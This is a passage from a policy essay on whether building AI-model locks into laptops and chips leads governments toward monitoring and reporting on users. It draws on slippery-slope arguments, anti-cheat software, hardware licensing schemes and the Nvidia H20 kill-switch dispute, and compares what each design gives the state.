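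So the third premise is false as stated. Device reporting offers speed and a chance to find people who have not yet harmed anyone. A state can usually manage without that advantage for fraud or ordinary hacking, because it can punish people afterwards, but an arrest after an engineered epidemic comes too late. Informants also reduce privacy. A country that pays people to report what their neighbours do on their computers is still carrying out surveillance, even if the computers themselves do not monitor anyone.

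### How much evasion a state will accept

States routinely tolerate some lawbreaking. MacCarthy points out that governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child pornography although some people break each of these laws. California's new printer law does not even make it a crime to disable the blocking software. A state could likewise accept that some people will get past a lock on AI.

Whether it should depends partly on the harm. Suppose that 1,000 people want to misuse a model, and a lock stops 400 of them. If each would do about the same amount of ordinary harm, the total falls by 40%, and a government might be content with that. Now suppose instead that each person who gets through has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If n people get through and their chances are independent:

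chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

| People stopped | People who get through | Ordinary harm remaining | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 400 | 600 | 60% | 45% |
| 800 | 200 | 20% | 18% |
| 949 | 51 | 5% | 5% |

The lock cuts the expected number of catastrophes by 40%, from 1 to 0.6, but it lowers the chance of at least one only from 63% to 45%. That chance matters more than the expected number if even a single catastrophe would be unbearable.

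The table also shows why a government might go further than the lock. Stopping the first 400 people lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 18 percentage points, and stopping the next 400 lowers it by 27. With ordinary harm, stopping each group of 400 prevents the same amount of harm. If monitoring and reporting could stop the second 400, adding them would reduce the risk of a catastrophe more than the lock did.

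This effect depends on the danger being large to begin with. If each person had only a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the lock would reduce the total risk from 0.1% to 0.06%, a 40% reduction that matches the share of people who give up. The example also assumes that the lock stops dangerous and harmless people equally often, which overstates the lock's benefit. If the 400 who give up would never have caused a catastrophe, and the whole risk comes from the other 600, the chance of a catastrophe stays at 63%.

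Governments may not act on calculations like this in advance. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, expects them to resist even small precautions against open-weight models until the first disaster and then overreact. He thinks this is tolerable for hacking and probably for bioterrorism, because small attacks would come before large ones. He argues that AI would make an attack twice as deadly before it made one a thousand times as deadly, and he expects the government to panic and ban everything once an AI-assisted anthrax campaign has killed two people. He concedes that there might be no small attack first, because bioterrorism is so rare and AI is improving so fast.

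If Alexander is right, the fourth premise stays false for years and then suddenly becomes true. A legislature could require a lock in calm times, sincerely intending to accept some evasion, and a later one could require reporting too, within weeks after an attack.

### Logical, technical and political escalation

When people say that restriction leads to monitoring, they may mean that it requires monitoring by definition, that it doesn't work without monitoring, or that voters who accept restriction will later accept monitoring.

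Restriction does not by definition involve monitoring. A microwave oven refuses to run with its door open and keeps no record. A better argument that one leads to the other concerns the reasons given for the restriction. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, an article on slippery slopes, treats them primarily as slopes of argument, because an action in law and public policy usually needs a justification, and a justification for one step may also cover the next. If lawmakers defend a lock on the grounds that nobody has any right to run a forbidden model in private, they will find it hard to object to reporting the people who do. They will have a reason to oppose reporting if they instead defend the lock as a way to stop casual misuse while leaving people unwatched.

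The technical claim is true of some designs, such as a licence that meters computation, but not of a fixed cap on the connections between chips. Better engineering can remove some leaks, like the one in Apple's certificate checks, but the state can't use it to find out how many people have broken the lock, which is why the third premise matters.

Political escalation can happen even if the lock works well on its own. Volokh, a law professor, explains how a first decision can make a second one more likely even when everyone can see the difference between them. Voters who support only the first step can end up with the second because of how other people vote.

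### When the first step makes the next one cheap

In Volokh's main example, a town considers putting video cameras on street lamps. Of its voters, 20% oppose any cameras, 20% want cameras only if the police quickly erase the recordings and do not use face recognition, and 60% want permanent recordings and face recognition. But 30% of the people in each of the last two groups think any camera system costs too much. A proposal for the full system would get:

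60% × 0.7 = 42%

A proposal for the limited system would also attract the moderates:

60% × 0.7 + 20% × 0.7 = 56%

The town installs the limited system, and a few years later someone proposes adding face recognition. The town has already paid for the cameras, so cost is no longer an objection, and 60% vote in favour. The moderates' votes for the limited system made this possible, and they now have a system they never wanted.

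A lock on AI could have the same effect. To make laptops refuse forbidden models, a government would need secure chips, an authority that signs the rules and a way to update them. Blocking particular requests would also require a classifier that reads them. Most of this would also serve a reporting system, so the government might need little more than a software update and a server to add reporting.

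Volokh suggests asking whether a first step gives the government information, tools, experience or legal power that would make a later step easier. Gun registration shows the police which homes to search. It may also give them legal grounds for a search, since an entry in the register is evidence that a person has a gun. A lock that keeps no record provides neither the information nor the legal grounds. It mainly gives the government tools and experience, so it does less to make later steps easier than a register of everyone who owns a powerful graphics card.

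The town could also buy equipment that cannot take the next step. *Slippery Slope June*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy blog, mentions cameras that are incompatible with face recognition technology. For a laptop, that would mean a lock with no network connection and no memory to store a log. A fixed cap on connections between chips could meet this standard, but a classifier that needs regular updates could not, because updates require a connection and let the manufacturer change what the classifier does.

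Volokh argues that a constitutional right can make a modest restriction easier to pass, because people who fear the next step know that the courts would block it. A firm legal ban on reporting could therefore win votes for a lock, if voters trusted the courts to enforce the ban.

### When people dislike seeing a law broken

Volokh also describes a slope that begins with weak enforcement. In one example, marijuana is legal and any change in the law needs 55% of the vote. A strict ban fails with 50%, but a lightly enforced ban passes with 60%. Then 20% of voters, who had opposed any ban, decide that an unenforced law is even worse than a strict one. They join the supporters of strict enforcement, which passes with 60%. Only 50% would vote to make marijuana legal again, so the strict ban stays, even though nobody has changed their mind about marijuana.

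Volokh once missed such a slope. He wrote an article supporting cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights, so that the authorities could fine the driver. Readers pointed out that drivers might hide their faces with hats and sunglasses, which would create pressure to fine the car's owner instead, whoever was driving. Volokh did not mind that result, but other supporters of the cameras might have. If people disguised forbidden models to get them past a lock, a government could face similar pressure to punish the owner of any laptop on which the lock had failed.

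The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022) lists several things that could strengthen this reaction. Politicians, for example, would often rather increase enforcement than admit that a law was a mistake. A ban also leads the most law-abiding people to stop the banned activity, so those who continue look less sympathetic and voters are more willing to treat them harshly. If AI were locked, most hobbyists and students would comply. A security researcher who broke the lock for a good reason would then belong to a small group that the public associated with criminals.

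These mechanisms are plausible, but they are not based on measurements. Volokh made up the voters in his examples, and the slippery slopes disappear if those voters have different preferences. He notes that gun confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but says nobody can be sure that registration helped cause it. Companies have sometimes dropped reporting and kept the restriction, as Apple did when it abandoned its plan to notify parents but kept the blurring.

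### Anti-cheat software

In online games, restriction, monitoring and reporting grew together on people's own computers. Cheaters use programs that aim for them or show them opponents through walls. Game companies once looked for these programs with ordinary software. Cheat makers then moved their programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where they could give ordinary software false information about what was running. Riot Games' */dev/null* gives this as the company's reason for installing its own kernel program.

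The resulting program, Vanguard, started whenever the computer did, because a cheat that loads first can hide from anything that loads later. Some cheaters turned to plug-in hardware that reads the game's memory directly and passes it to a second computer. Riot responded by using the motherboard's security features. After finding a flaw in them, it blocked some players from starting *Valorant* until they updated their firmware. *Riot taunts would-be hackers using physical hardware to cheat* (PC Gamer, May 2026) covered another update aimed at this equipment.

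Dorner and Klausner (2024), in *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit*, examined four leading anti-cheat systems, relying on analyses by security researchers and cheat developers. They scored each system on seven features of rootkits, such as evading detection, starting before or with the operating system, and sending out information. Two of the four, Vanguard and FACEIT Anti-Cheat, had at least four of these features, their threshold for calling a system rootkit-like.

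The systems below that threshold also collect a lot. BattlEye checks which programs are running and whether the computer is connected to a known seller of cheats, and it regularly sends details of the running programs to a server. If it suspects a player, the server sends more scanning code to the player's computer. Easy Anti-Cheat logs the drivers (programs that control hardware) that the computer loads and sends the log to its own servers. So how deeply a program sits in the computer is a poor guide to how much it reports. Riot made a similar point in defending its kernel program, which it said gave it no new ability to spy because an ordinary program could already read people's private files.

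Riot escalated its anti-cheat measures a long way without insisting on catching everyone. Koskinas writes that cheaters still affect about 0.7% of ranked matches on PCs in *Valorant* and *League of Legends*. He defends imperfect security by comparing it to door locks, which are worth having even though lockpicks exist.

Riot has also reduced its monitoring by letting players whose computers meet certain security requirements run Vanguard only while they play. About 35% of players had computers that already qualified. The change relies on a feature Microsoft added to Windows, which keeps a tamper-evident record of the name and fingerprint of every driver loaded since the computer started. Vanguard can read this record when the game begins, so it no longer has to run all day. Riot has in effect replaced constant observation with a short log and a more tightly locked computer, which is less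 intrusive but still involves monitoring.

A government that locked laptops against certain uses of AI would face some of the same pressures as game companies. Cheat makers test their products against the latest defences and then improve the cheats, and people selling ways around an AI lock would do the same. Game companies also want to ban cheaters, not just block them, and they need evidence to do so. A state would likewise need evidence if it wanted to prosecute people for breaking the lock.

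But game companies can escalate more easily than a democratic government can. They can change their software without a vote or a court's approval, and a player who dislikes the change can uninstall the game. They can also shut out players who refuse to send the information, because an online match needs the company's server. No one has that power over a person running a model offline. To get similar leverage, a state would have to make the device depend on something that only the state could supply, such as the renewal of an operating licence. Expiring licences can enforce a lock without monitoring anyone, but they would also let a later government demand a report in exchange for each renewal.

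## What each design gives the state

A device that blocks some uses but never sends a report still gives a government power over its owner. Zittrain (2008), in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, describes radios in North Korea that, by law, can tune only to official broadcasts. The government controls which stations people can hear without learning who is listening. The Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes the opposite case, in which companies reconfigured car navigation systems to eavesdrop on the people inside because law enforcement demanded it. The police could hear what people said but did not control where they drove.

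Restriction alone lets a state control how a device is used without learning how people use it, as with the radio. Reporting lets the state learn about that use but gives it no direct control, as with the car. Monitoring provides the same kind of knowledge as reporting, but only once somebody opens the log.

Petrie and colleagues think that rules built into chips can protect privacy better than checks on compliance, because nobody has to look for violators. Such rules also give the rule-setter power over devices at little cost, whereas ordinary laws need people to enforce them. *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (Rich, 2013) cites more than 1.4 million arrests for drunk driving in the United States in 2010, each of which took police time. A legislature enforcing many more prohibitions this way would need many more officers, some of whom might choose not to enforce them. A rule in a device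 costs about the same to enforce on 100 million laptops as on 1,000, and adding an entry to a list of forbidden models costs almost nothing.

### Whether proof adds coercive power

Petrie and colleagues also argue that chips set up only for verification, a form of reporting in which owners prove how they used a chip, would give states no new coercive power. They add that determined states can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the same series, says that users would always know what they were proving and could refuse an illegal demand.

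It is true that a chip that only proves things cannot stop anyone from doing anything. But a state already has police, fines and prisons, and often lacks only the names of the people to use them on. Suppose that the fine for running a forbidden model is £10,000:

expected fine = chance that the police find out × £10,000

If the fine is £10,000 and the police find out about one user in 1,000, the expected fine is £10. If laptops report and the police find out about half of the users, the expected fine is £5,000. That is 500 times as large, although the legislature has not changed the law or paid for more officers.

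A laptop that can reliably prove which models it has run can also expose its owner to coercion. Secret ballots protect voters partly because nobody can prove how they voted, so an employer who threatens or bribes them has to take their word for it. The laptop's owner loses that kind of protection, because a police officer can ask for the proof and treat a refusal as suspicious. A right to refuse illegal demands doesn't help much if the government can make the demand legal.

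Gomes proposes capping how much computation chips can do on work they have not attested to. People who decline to prove what they are doing would get a slower machine, so the state would be using its control over the device to learn what people do with it.

The claim that verification adds no coercive power is more convincing for data centres, which Petrie and colleagues mainly have in mind. Data centres belong to companies with lawyers, and governments already track many of the chips in them. The claim is wrong for people at home, because a state that knows what they do can use its existing powers far more effectively.

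### A rule for everyone or a decision about one person

Petrie and colleagues distinguish rules, which are generally the same for everyone, from discretionary mechanisms, which let an authority decide about a particular device. A government that forbids a model on every laptop also forbids it to its own supporters, who may complain. If an authority instead issues a separate operating licence for each laptop, it can approve everybody's except one journalist's.

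Rules that apply to everyone can still single people out. *International Security Applications* warns that a group of states could agree on a rule that slows down a chip or model used mainly by one rival country. Within a country, a ban on a model that works in a minority's language would single out that minority. A rule could even list the identity numbers of the chips it applies to, and its victims would have to read the rule to find out that they were targeted.

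Location checks can also become discretionary. If a chip needs a landmark server's reply to keep working, the server's operator can disable the chip by not replying. Petrie and colleagues suggest making the chip's requests anonymous so that the operator cannot tell which one to ignore, but they note that the operator might then refuse to answer anonymous requests.

Since owners cannot forge a renewal, an authority can switch off a laptop by letting its licence expire. It doesn't have to publish an order or give a reason, and it can blame a backlog. If licences last a week, anyone who seizes the signing keys will control every licensed machine within a week.

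A company's update system can serve the same purpose, even if nobody designed it as an off-switch. Zittrain describes a patent dispute between TiVo, which makes digital video recorders, and the satellite television company EchoStar. In August 2006 a federal court in Texas gave EchoStar 30 days to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the millions of infringing recorders in customers' homes. EchoStar could have complied because the recorders regularly contacted it for new software. Customers who had done nothing wrong would then have lost a function they had paid for. When Zittrain wrote, the order was on hold during an appeal and EchoStar had not yet disabled any recorders.

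### Limiting the off-switch

Petrie and colleagues propose one safeguard, a permanent baseline of permitted computation. *International Security Applications* adds that a baseline allowing any sufficiently small computation would make it impossible to censor small models everywhere. On laptops, however, this baseline would prevent most enforcement. A baseline that permitted only certain approved models would allow more enforcement but protect owners less.

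Requiring several signatures is another safeguard, but its effect depends on what the signatures are for. Suppose that five bodies can sign licences, and that each has an independent 50% chance of refusing one to a dissident. The dissident's chance of getting a licence is then:

if all five must sign: 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

if one signature is enough: 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

*International Security Applications* suggests that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip working, so all of them would have to agree to disable it. For new rules, it favours requiring every major state to sign, so any one of them could block a change.

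Both arrangements weaken enforcement. A criminal needs a licence only from the most lenient state, and a new restriction can't take effect until the state least worried about the danger agrees to it. If old rules expire before the states agree on new ones, all the chips could lock, so a smaller number of states would need the power to extend the old rules. Within a single country, requiring five signatures gives no more protection than requiring one if the same minister appoints all five signatories.

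A "ratchet" would allow rules to become more permissive but never stricter. The simplest version lets owners decide whether to install each update. This would prevent anyone from forcing a reporting requirement on owners, but also from adding a newly published dangerous model to the list or making owners repair a flaw in the lock.

Petrie and colleagues also want the design to be open, so that anyone can examine it. Inspectors could take sample chips apart and compare them with the published plans. The mechanism that disables a chip after tampering would be separate from the processor that enforces the rules, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Openness helps less with the list of banned models, because a model's fingerprint is just a number. People reading a published list can tell that the government has banned a particular model only if they have the model and compute its fingerprint.

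*International Security Applications* sets out one of the most ambitious plans for enforcement in chips. Its simplest limit is to put enforcement only in specialised AI chips, and never in "individuals' personal communication devices". These clearly include laptops and phones, so the paper advises against enforcement on the machines that most people own.

### Nvidia's H20 and the fear of a kill switch

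On July 31, 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market under US export rules. The US government had allowed sales to resume about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the regulator's notice, which cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and said that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. Neither point shows that the H20 contained a shutdown switch. But a Chinese buyer cannot easily rule one out, and has good reason to worry that a foreign government could order Nvidia to use it.

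Nvidia denied having any such access. In August it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argued that chips should never have kill switches and called them a gift to hackers. Nvidia cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for itself. Researchers found serious flaws in it. Nvidia also compared a kill switch to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. The company had a commercial reason to say this, since it wanted to sell chips in China.

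The security argument is also a serious objection to expiring licences. Requiring several signatures makes a stolen key harder to misuse, but an attacker could shut down a hospital's scanners without a key by preventing renewals from reaching the chips. The parking brake comparison is about power, which better security doesn't address, because a dealership with a perfectly secure remote control would still decide who can drive.

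Nvidia contrasted kill switches with optional features that the user controls, such as "find my phone". Its own mining limiter fit neither category, because Nvidia announced the software openly but owners could not simply turn it off. The location software that Nvidia now plans to require of foreign cloud companies lets Nvidia locate chips but not shut them down remotely. Nvidia could still refuse to sell more chips to a customer whose chips have gone missing.

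### When nobody can break the law

Rich uses the term "impossibility structure" for a government mandate that makes a crime practically impossible for everyone. A lock on every laptop would count, but an alcohol interlock for convicted drivers doesn't, because a court has first found that the driver broke the law.

Rich raises the objection that people sometimes have to break an unjust law to get rid of it. Mildred and Richard Loving challenged their convictions under Virginia's ban on interracial marriage, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1967. Convictions also led the Court to overturn Texas's bans on flag burning in 1989 and private gay sex in 2003. If a machine had made these acts impossible, there would have been no convictions to appeal.

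People may not realise that the government has taken an option away from them. Zittrain reports that Chinese regulators make unwanted websites fail to load, and that most people then visit another site. By contrast, the public noticed when the US government in the 1970s briefly required that new cars not start unless the driver wore a seat belt. After an outcry, Congress forbade the requirement.

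Some legal writing goes further and proposes a "right to violate the law" as a constitutional limit on technology that forces compliance. Rich doesn't believe in a right to commit crimes. In an op-ed quoted in Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*, he accepts perfect prevention for strict-liability offences, where guilt does not depend on intent, but he thinks it threatens freedom of thought for most other offences. His distinction matches what a device can check, since a device cannot detect intent.

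In December 2018, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that police systems that compare car number plates with a wanted list interfere with the rights of every driver they check, even if there is no match and the system deletes the plate at once. A check inside a laptop is different because the police never receive the data, but the owner could still argue that the state needs a good reason to impose it.

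An owner who knows about the rule behind a refusal can sue. If the rule blocks lawful speech, an American court might treat it as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which US constitutional law strongly disfavours. But suing is harder than defending oneself in a criminal trial, where the state has to prove its case and must provide a lawyer if a defendant facing prison cannot afford one. An owner whose laptop refuses a request has to find and pay a lawyer and then prove that the refusal happened, which few people would do over a single request.

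Rich therefore suggests that such systems could keep a meaningful record of decisions that affect a protected interest, so that people can challenge mistakes. This conflicts with privacy, because a record of refusals shows what the owner tried to do. A laptop could avoid the conflict by showing a signed notice that names the rule and the request, without keeping a copy. Owners who want to sue could save the notice themselves.

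### What prevention spares people

Rich also gives the best reply to his own objection. People whom a machine prevents from committing a crime don't go to prison, which costs the state almost $24,000 a year per prisoner and can ruin the prisoner's family. The police don't have to stop and question suspects, some of whom are innocent. At roadside checks for drunk drivers, police arrest about 1% of the drivers they stop, so they delay about 99 others for each arrest. A lock also works the same way for everyone, which leaves no room for an officer or prosecutor to target people because of their race.

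This reply is convincing for laws that almost everyone accepts. A teenager who asks a model for malware on impulse is much better off with a refusal than with a criminal record.

The reply fails if the law itself is unjust. A machine that enforced the ban on interracial marriage would have spared the Lovings an arrest, but it would also have kept them from marrying. Even a good law needs exceptions. Rich mentions drivers who speed to get an injured person to hospital. A police officer can let them go, but a car that cannot exceed the limit needs a built-in exception, which other drivers will abuse.

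### A banned model under each design

Suppose all 10 million laptops in a country check for models that could help someone make a biological weapon. A dissident group publishes a model that answers questions about a banned book, and 50,000 people download it. The government then adds that model's fingerprint to the list the laptops check against. This requires no new technology, and critics of phone scanning warned of this kind of extension.

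If the laptops only block models, the model stops working on all 50,000 of them as soon as they receive the new list. The owners soon notice, although many will think the file is damaged if the laptop shows only a loading error. The government does not learn who the owners are. The group can get around the ban until the next update by publishing a slightly altered model. If a later government removes the entry, the model will work again for everyone who kept the file. But if the ban lasted through an election campaign, people will have voted without reading what they otherwise would have.

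If the laptops only monitor, the model keeps working and nobody notices a change. A laptop that logs every model it runs also has entries from before the ban, so the police can find out who used the model while it was still legal. A lock affects only use after the ban. Logging exposes only the people whose laptops the police open. If the police examined 1,000 laptops at random, they would expect to find the model on five, but they would probably choose known activists and find more. A later government can have the unread logs deleted, but the police will still know what they learned from the logs they read.

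In the reporting design, each laptop sends a message when its owner runs the model, and the government may soon have most of the 50,000 names. The owners probably won't notice. If the government also uses a classifier to find people who quote the book, and it wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other laptops, the list gains almost 10,000 people who have nothing to do with the book or the model, and about one name in six is wrong.

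The government could use the list to control these people without arresting them all. If it arrested 50 and made sure the rest heard about it, many would delete the model themselves. A later government could destroy the list, but it could not be sure that nobody had kept a copy.

Restriction is the least dangerous design for the 50,000 users because it doesn't identify any of them. It may be the most damaging for the book, since it stops readers whether or not they are afraid. A state that combined restriction with reporting would stop the model from responding and also learn who had tried to use it.

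The table compares what a state gains from each design used alone. It lists expiring licences separately from other restrictions because these licences let an authority choose individual devices.

| | Same restriction for everyone | Expiring licence for each device | Monitoring | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | None about individual users | Which devices request renewals, and when | Whatever is in the log, once someone opens it | Whatever the device sends, as soon as it arrives |
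| Control | Direct, over every device with a working lock | Direct, over any licensed device once its licence expires | Indirect, through punishment or fear | Indirect, but stronger because the state can find more people |
| Selectivity | Low for individuals, though a rule can target a group's model | High | High, because officials choose whose log to open | High, because officials choose whom to pursue |
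| Visibility | Owners notice refusals, but may not learn the reason | Owners notice the shutdown, but may mistake it for a delay | Low until someone uses the log against its owner | Low until the authority acts |
| Reversibility | The state can lift the rule, but people cannot recover lost time | The state can renew the licence, but people cannot recover lost time | Deletion works only if nobody has read or copied the log | Deletion cannot undo what recipients have learned or copied |
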